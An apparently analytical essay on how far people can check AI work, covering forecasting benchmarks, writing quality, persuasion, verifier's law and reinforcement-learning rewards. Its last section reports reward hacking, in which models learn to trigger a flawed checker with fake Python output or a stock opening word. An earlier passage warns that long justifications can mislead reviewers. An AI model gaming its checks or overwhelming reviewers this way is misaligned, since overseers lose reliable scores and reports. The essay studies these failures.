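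Models can also find the answers online. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter by searching for pages relevant to 393 resolved questions and excluding anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo it was 55%. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned an article from 2016, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

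El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which they had found pages that gave the answer. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, barely better than saying 50% every time. With the pages that leaked most, its score was 0.108. That improvement is about eight times the gap between models and superforecasters earlier in 2026. The average effect on a backtest would be smaller, because all 93 of these questions had a serious leak.

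A model may also remember events from its training, and developers' stated cutoff dates aren't a reliable guide to what it knows. Telling it to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. The safest backtests use events from after the model's release and copies of web pages saved before the outcome. But if the model is new, there are few such events, and the researcher has to wait for more.

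Asking about future events prevents a model from looking up the answers, but not from copying other people's forecasts. Many ForecastBench questions come from public markets, so a model can find the current market price and give that as its forecast. The copied forecast is good but shows nothing about the model's own judgement, so Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast.

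### Forecasts that contradict each other

Related forecasts can be checked against each other before the outcome is known, because they have to obey the laws of probability. A set of forecasts that breaks those laws must contain a mistake. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, credit the idea to a 2023 paper by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, who found that GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%.

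In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's share prices. One model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall and a 38.33% chance of a small rise, which add up to 78.33%. When asked separately for the chance of either, it answered 81.67%.

A gambler could exploit this if the model had to accept bets at its own odds. The gambler pays a total of 78.33 cents for two tickets, one that pays a dollar after a small fall and one that pays a dollar after a small rise. The gambler also sells the model, for 81.67 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar after either. If the price moves slightly, the gambler collects a dollar and owes a dollar. If it moves a lot, no ticket pays. Either way, the gambler keeps about 3.3 cents. Bets that guarantee a profit like this are called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the number of dollars at stake,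 here three, to get about 1.1 cents. At least one of the three forecasts must therefore be wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points, though nobody can tell which.

Models differ much more in consistency than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across the 15 models, while their Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to a question could make a model's answers ten times less consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had found that most models did very well on two simple measures of consistency, but Andrews and Sarkar asked about many more combinations of events, which created more chances for contradictions.

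Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, because the laws of probability limit how forecasts relate to one another but not whether they match events. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain in a desert is consistent, even though rain there is unlikely. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes several of the standard checks. A consistency test that uses correctly matched questions therefore never rejects a fully correct set of forecasts, but it can accept very bad ones.

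Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in other kinds of consistency. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1. Asking a language model to reconcile the related forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set also removed every contradiction, and improved the score by 2.8%.

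Yuan and colleagues got their best results from a small model they had trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It reduced contradictions by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Some of the improvement in the score probably came from having more forecasts to work with, since averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event improved it by 6.6%. Training for accuracy may also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of events made its forecasts more consistent, although nobody had trained it for consistency.

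### Judging a forecast before the event

People who have to act on a forecast can't wait for the outcome. They could ask a good human forecaster for a second opinion, but the best models are now about as accurate as the best people. If a superforecaster and a top model disagree, either one could easily be closer to the truth.

People could also read the forecaster's reasoning. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the reasoning contains useful information, because their trained model's improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when it could see only the probabilities. But that model had learned from nearly a year of questions with known outcomes. People rarely get so much feedback on the forecasts they read, and for ten-year forecasts they get none in time to use it.

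A forecaster's credentials don't establish whether a forecast is right. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the future of the cold war. They couldn't all have been right. Agreement between experts is also weak evidence, since they may share mistaken assumptions.

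AI progress is a recent example. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

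Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved mathematical problem by December 2027.

People who judged optimistic forecasts in advance were often wrong too. Many readers accused Todd's March 2025 article on AI timelines of repeating company hype, but he now thinks it was too cautious. In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Superforecasters have an excellent record on world events but still underestimated AI, so a good record in one field is limited evidence of accuracy in another.

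Todd's results are weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. He chose which ones to include after seeing what happened, and nearly all of them depend on how fast AI improves, so anyone optimistic about AI in general would have done well on most of them. Todd also finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as most of the forecasters, including him, correctly expected.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd puts the figure at 70 to 90% and still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Readers in 2025 would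 have been wrong to dismiss every dramatic prediction as hype, since some were among the best, even though this one expected progress too soon.

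## Judging the quality of writing

An essay's quality can't be checked against a later event, the way a forecast can. Readers can tell at once whether a page is clear and whether they enjoy it, but checking whether its claims are true and its sources support them takes more work. Good judges can read a story carefully and still disagree about its literary merit.

Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy for people to supervise. They accept that it has no exact criteria, but say people can still provide a reliable training signal, and that this helps explain why models already write well. The evidence supports this view for some kinds of writing and contradicts it for others.

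### What general readers prefer

The best-known early study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (Porter and Machery, 2024), found that readers judged AI poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by real people. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each of the 1,634 participants read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the same poet's style. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Nature Asia reports that those who knew nothing about the authors preferred the AI poems.

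Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the AI poems in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). These views are compatible, since people may enjoy simple verse that a critic finds banal. The model is long out of date, so the experiment is now more useful as evidence about readers than about AI.

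Results for fiction are similar. In *Bot or not* (published version August 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant one story, written by either a person or an AI model. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the study's 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The experiment used only six stories, so a different set might have reversed these small differences.

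### Trained readers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how trained writers and general readers judge human and AI writing. The study recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, who, like several AI models, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

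At first the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt, with kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, in brackets.

| AI excerpts | Judged on | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Quality | 27% (0.41) | 57% (0.08) |
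| Prompted only | Likeness to the author's style | 29% (0.58) | 51% (0.10) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 58% (0.67) | 70% (0.12) |
| Fine-tuned | Likeness to the author's style | 74% (0.54) | 80% (0.26) |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The paper divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI excerpt with probability x, the ratio is (x/(1 − x))². A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the prompted AI's writing about 27% of the time. They preferred the human writing strongly, by nearly three to one, but much less than the eightfold preference the paper describes.

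General readers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. On the quality of prompted writing, two of them would pick the same excerpt only about 55% of the time, so one person's rating is a poor guide to what the next person will like. Developers can average thousands of ratings to get a stable result, but here the average favoured writing that trained readers mostly rejected. More ratings would not have removed the disagreement between the two groups, so developers have to decide whose taste to train on.

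The trained readers' greater consistency doesn't show that they were right, since they came from similar programmes and may have learned the same dislikes. They tended to reject excerpts that an AI detector rated as machine-like, partly because these contained more clichés. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, suggests that fine-tuning changed experts' preferences more than lay readers' because it removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had helped experts identify AI text. We can't tell how much of the experts' original preference came from the quality of the writing and how much from dislike of a familiar style.

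### Longer texts

A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot. In 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal blind test with eight stories of about 350 words, and readers preferred the AI-written ones (PC Gamer, *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*). Lawrence (2025) believes humans would win every time with 20,000-word novellas, but says he couldn't have persuaded enough people to read them or busy authors to write them.

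*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) tested translations at a more realistic length. Fifteen avid readers compared published human translations with AI translations of the first 8,000 or so words of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Two readers compared each novel, and they preferred to continue with the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. A day later, they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words and chose the human version 522 times out of 772, a statistically significant result.

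Close reading only slightly increased the preference for the human translation, from 63% for whole excerpts to 68% for passages. It was useful mainly because it produced many more comparisons, but it also showed that the AI translation varied more in quality within a book. Readers still found much of the AI translation acceptable. They were fairly or very willing to read on after 54% of the AI excerpts, compared with 66% of the human ones.

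Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including AI judges, scored the AI translations higher than the professional ones. A developer who relied on those measures would have concluded that the AI already translated better than the professionals.

### Knowing who wrote it

Readers in the translation study identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 comparisons, and they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) measured this bias by asking 556 people to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, using both correct and false labels. People favoured writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. The bias was 34.3 points among 13 AI models that did the same task, so using AI judges doesn't remove the problem.

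Readers' bias against AI writing seems to apply to many kinds of creative writing. PsyPost describes five experiments in which researchers varied the form, the emotional tone and whether the characters were humans or robots. Readers consistently gave lower ratings when they thought a machine had written the text. Researchers therefore need to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a text to measure the quality of the writing, but the results of such blind tests may not predict how much people would enjoy a book openly sold as AI-written.

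### Length and citations in chatbot answers

People also rate AI writing when they use chatbots. In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The researchers analysed over 12,000 votes with a formula that separates the strength of a model from features of its answer:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (difference in the feature)

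If two models are equally strong and A's answer is one unit longer on a normalised scale, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), where β is the coefficient for answer length. This β was 0.334, so the longer answer would win about 58% of the time. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so an answer one unit higher on that scale would win about 55% of the time.

Longer answers may be more useful, and the study didn't vary length experimentally. The effect of length was less than half as large for simple factual questions, where extra words add less. Usefulness is a less plausible explanation for the result for citations. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them, and found that users gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations (β = 0.273) as for supporting ones (β = 0.285).

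Other groups of users were more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found a length effect of only 0.141 and a clear preference for citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer total citations, and that a mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by about ten percentage points. But in *OmniScientist* (2025), the number of citations almost decided the votes for literature reviews. This may be partly because readers can see a missing reference on the page, but have to open a source to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

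### Fact-checking a long report

Experts miss many errors even when they open the sources. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports that AI models had written in answer to the specialists' own questions. Each specialist had published on the subject and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

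The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (61%) and 56 incorrectly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the claims, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. If the scoring distinguished only supported claims from unsupported ones, the specialists must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, a false acceptance rate of 28% to 47%. They may have found the reports' own errors easier or harder to spot than the planted ones. Such unplanted errors were also common, since 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported.

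Checking 944 claims also took experts and the research team more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds of rechecking. A report with 200 such claims, which most people would read in an afternoon, would take around 85 hours to check, or about two working weeks.

The specialists did better when they could compare their verdicts with an AI checker's evidence. Their accuracy was 80% after the first round and 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers. In the first round, the checker was right about 40 claims that the specialists had got wrong, and they changed their minds on 32. It was wrong about 23 claims that they had got right, and they kept the correct answer on 19. But both were wrong about 16 claims, and the specialists corrected none of them.

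Bowkis and colleagues are therefore too general when they call writing easy to supervise. Their claim holds for short texts meant to appeal to the people who rate them. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, for example, 21 raters preferred AI-written titles to the published ones in 61.8% of comparisons, and their preference is most of what matters when judging a title's appeal. People can judge literature reliably only after someone has chosen the audience. The facts in a long report can be judged by clear criteria, but checking them takes so long that raters who only read the report will often reward unsupported claims.

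### When the text persuades the judge

Persuasive writing is also hard to judge because reading it can change the opinion a person judges it by. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how strongly AI can change opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, messaged a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The table compares their change in agreement with that of people who chatted about something non-political.

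| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies and prepared for about eight hours. Some then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but coaching did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

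The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human response times and message lengths, it did no better than the coached debaters. Confident wording does not explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

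The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

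People might also encounter persuasion while using a chatbot for something else. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some then had one openly persuasive conversation.

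The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while the hidden arguments moved it by one point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a broader three-question scale, the hidden arguments had a small but significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had occasion to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to encourage more. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

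Timing probably exaggerates the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues had found that persuasion fades. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument in the 24 hours before the survey, receiving one had an estimated effect about two-fifths as large as the open conversation's. This estimate is rough because the group was not randomly chosen.

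The result is reassuring about hidden persuasion in everyday chats, but less reassuring about human review of AI work. A reviewer who reads a model's case for its own answer gives the subject sustained attention, much like a participant in the open conversation. If more claims make a case more convincing whether or not they are true, a long justification can lead the reviewer to approve an answer that doesn't deserve it. A reviewer who checks the claims against outside sources should be harder to mislead than the participants in these experiments, who had little reason to look anything up. But each claim takes 25 minutes to check, so few reviewers will check them all.

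## Whether models improve most where checking is cheap

A computer can check a very long formal proof in minutes, while specialists and researchers spent about 25 minutes checking each claim in an AI-written report. People will be able to check most of what models do well if models improve mainly at work that is easy to check, but if models improve at everything together, a growing share of their good work will be impossible for anyone to judge.

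Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and developers can reward only what can be scored, so models should improve most on tasks with good checks. But skill can also spread to tasks that a model wasn't trained on, which is called generalisation. For example, a model that has learned to reason about mathematics may also get better at planning an experiment, although nobody scored its plans. Generalisation can therefore widen the gap between what models do well and what people can check.

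### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for a task to be trainable, and the table pairs each with a task that doesn't meet it.

| Condition | A task that fails it |
|---|---|
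| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Writing fiction, where trained and general readers prefer different work |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Writing a long research report |
| The check can handle many solutions at once | Writing code that a maintainer has to read |
| The score closely follows real quality | Fixing a bug when the tests cover only part of it |
| The score ranks solutions from better to worse | Proving a theorem, which Lean only accepts or rejects |

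Most benchmarks fail the last condition too, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a finer score. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by proposing solutions, scoring them and trying again. It doesn't matter whether the skill carries over to other problems, because the goal is only to solve this one.

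Wei doesn't say how to measure verifiability, so his law is a rule of thumb. It is also a rule about training, so a model could still be good at a task nobody can score if it learned the necessary skills elsewhere.

### How scores change a model

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts the same problem several times, say eight. A program compares each answer with the key, or runs the code against the tests, and gives one point for a pass and none for a failure. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

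advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The procedure makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the passing attempts, including the reasoning before the answer, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. It limits how much the model can change in one update. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, even if nobody could have described those habits in advance.

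If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from them. So even a perfect check doesn't help train a model on a task it always fails.

Partial credit helps with this. A developer can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another language model score each attempt against it. Suppose four summaries of a court case score 3, 5, 5 and 7 out of 10. None is good, but the best has an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41, so the model still learns to write more like the best and less like the worst.

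Rubrics let developers train models on tasks that have no exact answer. People write the criteria once, and a judge model applies them to any number of attempts, which meets Wei's conditions on speed and volume. Agreement and accuracy are harder to achieve, and Yang and colleagues stress that the scores remain proxies for what people wanted. A rubric can easily include a criterion such as whether a paper reports its sample size. But if the criterion is whether the research question was worth studying, the score depends on the judge model's own judgement, because nobody has managed to write down how to decide that.

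Some methods reward a model for being confident, or for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question, without using any human criteria. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

This weakens the argument that rewards keep models close to what people can check. The argument holds when the reward comes from an answer key, because people can use the key as easily as a training program can. But a judge model can score work that no person has assessed, and if its verdicts are reasonably accurate, models will improve at that work without people getting any better at checking it.

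### The case for a growing divide

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, AI agents attempted open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

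METR published similar results in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some of the capabilities METR tracks kept improving exponentially.

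These results are strong evidence that models are worse at open-ended research than at coding. It is unclear whether the gap is growing, because CRUX has published only its first round of results and a trend needs at least two. METR had earlier estimated that a gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts was widening, but the widening mostly disappeared when METR counted only the best models of their time.

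Even with several rounds, an imperfect check makes progress look slower than it is. If a share p of the work is good, the share that a check accepts is ps + (1 − p)f, which equals f + p(s − f). When p rises by 20 points, the accepted share rises by only 20 × (s − f) points:

| Check | s | f | Visible improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20 |
| Fairly good | 0.9 | 0.3 | 12 |
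| Barely better than chance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

A model that improved equally at mathematics and at choosing research topics would therefore seem to improve much faster at mathematics. A plot of the two scores would show a widening gap caused entirely by differences in how the two skills are checked.

Models have also improved quickly at some work that has no answer key. In the GDPval study of office tasks, the share of work that professionals rated as good as a human expert's or better rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released about 15 months later. Professionals can judge such work in a couple of hours, and developers can train on their judgements, so the gain isn't necessarily generalisation. But it is evidence against the idea that models improve only where a program can score the work.

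### OpenAI's success rates by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Period in 2026 | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
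| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | August to mid-October | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. If success followed ease of checking, agents should have done better on this code than at monitoring training runs. Engineers can run the code, compare its output with the old version's and measure its speed, but they can't easily tell whether an agent monitoring a training run has missed something. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering, where developers have had plenty of automatic scoring to train models with.

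Difficulty probably explains more of the pattern than ease of checking does. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, while much of the work of monitoring training runs may be routine. If nine in ten checks find a healthy run, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 90% of the time. Ease of checking may even lower the measured success rate. Engineers soon notice when serving code doesn't work, but if an agent misses a fault in a training run and nobody else spots it, the attempt may count as a success.

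Serving code might also be harder to check than it seems, since a realistic trial could need many machines and a lot of traffic. Without separate measures of how difficult each task is and how well people can check it, the two rates are weak evidence for or against Wei's law. They also cover a single period, so they can't show whether the gap between the two kinds of task is growing.

The figures for different task lengths cover two dates. Between those dates, success rose by 23 points on the shorter tasks and 22 on the longer ones, so there is no sign that agents improved only on short tasks. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the rise may not reflect better models.

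### A task scored on 14 requirements

A task can look uncheckable because the attempts at it are still bad. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher gave 12 models spanning three years of progress three attempts each at reproducing an experiment that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018. In the 2018 experiment, a small image classifier has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. A correct program has to train the classifier and search ahead for each player's best moves.

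The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 got neither half of the program right, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest code. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a real search and a real debate. Programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. From GPT-5 onwards most attempts largely worked, including all three by GPT-5.6.

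The number of requirements the program met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but someone who recorded only whether the program was correct would have seen almost only failures until GPT-5, and then sudden success.

A pass mark that requires everything to be right will often produce a jump like this. Suppose a model meets each of 14 requirements with the same probability, and that they are independent:

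| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The improvement from 50% to 80% is the largest in the table, but someone who sees only finished programs would hardly notice it. If training rewarded only complete success, the improvement would hardly change the rewards either. At 50%, the chance that even one of eight attempts passes is about 1 in 2,000, so there would almost never be anything to reward. Giving points for each requirement met would separate better attempts from worse ones, but in 2023 the attempts were so far from correct that a developer might have concluded that no check could do this.

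The same thing could be happening with open-ended research. The reviewers' rejection of the CRUX papers and METR's verdict on the evaluation designs are both pass-or-fail results, so models could be improving steadily without yet passing. Reviewers could check for this by grading each model's papers on a detailed scale and doing the same with later models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

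But the experiment covered only one task, which was mostly programming with a published description of the right result. A patient person could have written the 14 requirements in 2018. Nobody has an equivalent list for a good research idea, and experts might disagree about what to put on one. The experiment is a reason not to infer a lack of progress from repeated failure, but it can't show that models are getting better at choosing what to study.

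### Skills that leave no record

Wei supports his law by observing that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also remarks that a benchmark would have trouble becoming popular if it failed any of his first four conditions, which undercuts his argument because it suggests a selection effect. If researchers mostly build benchmarks for tasks they can score, benchmark results will show progress on checkable tasks whether or not models are also improving at the rest.

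The same effect can make models look better than they are. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he estimated that on 1 September 2026 the best models could do, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which was about 12 minutes.

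The comparison exaggerates the problem if researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks, an objection critics have raised with Naam. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. Messy work also isn't always hard to check. Writing a program to fit a badly documented system is messy, but people may find out within minutes whether the program runs.

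Records of real use also have gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more work across these phases between January and August 2026, but researchers rarely gave them high-level planning. The researchers may have found the agents bad at it, or been unwilling to rely on plans they couldn't check. Either way, OpenAI has few attempts to count in the phase that is probably hardest to check.

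Narayanan thinks agents may soon overcome the weaknesses that CRUX found. He also argues that a rise in scientific output is obvious immediately, while real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Researchers could get some evidence earlier by asking models to choose between research directions that people have already tried, though this would leave out directions that nobody thought worth pursuing.

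## What training does with a checker's mistakes

A model in training learns from everything a check accepts, including the bad work it accepts by mistake. Random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of attempts. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as accepting bad work that opens confidently, the model can learn to trigger them, and the check then makes them far more often than before training.

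### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a program marks sums and gets one verdict in five wrong at random. Right answers earn a point 80% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time, and no style of wrong answer earns more than any other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures the strength of this signal by subtracting the rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones, which gives 0.6 here. In its idealised analysis, a model improves when the difference is positive, learns nothing when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative.

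Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* describes a Qwen model whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though researchers had reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. With correct verdicts, it reached 75.9%. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, and in another study random errors lowered some models' scores by as much as 30.7 points. Random errors can therefore do lasting damage, especially when the developer can do only a fixed amount of training.

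Systematic errors can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on long sums, using a checker that knew the right answers but had a deliberate fault. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with no fault, but ended at 0.6% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model had learned to write imitation Python code and make up the output, rather than simply add the word to its usual working.

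When the word that earned a point was "Certainly", accuracy stuck at 64.3%. The model opened its answers with "Certainly" and still mostly did the sum correctly. But once nearly every answer earned a point, right answers no longer scored above the group average, so training did little to improve the model's accuracy. The two words had different effects because bad arithmetic usually accompanied "Python" but not "Certainly".

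The checker's error rate before training did not predict how well training went. In one version, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that range, so the checker accepted wrong answers in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes, but training went worse, probably because this pushed the model to always err in that direction.

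Systematic false rejections did less harm in these experiments. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

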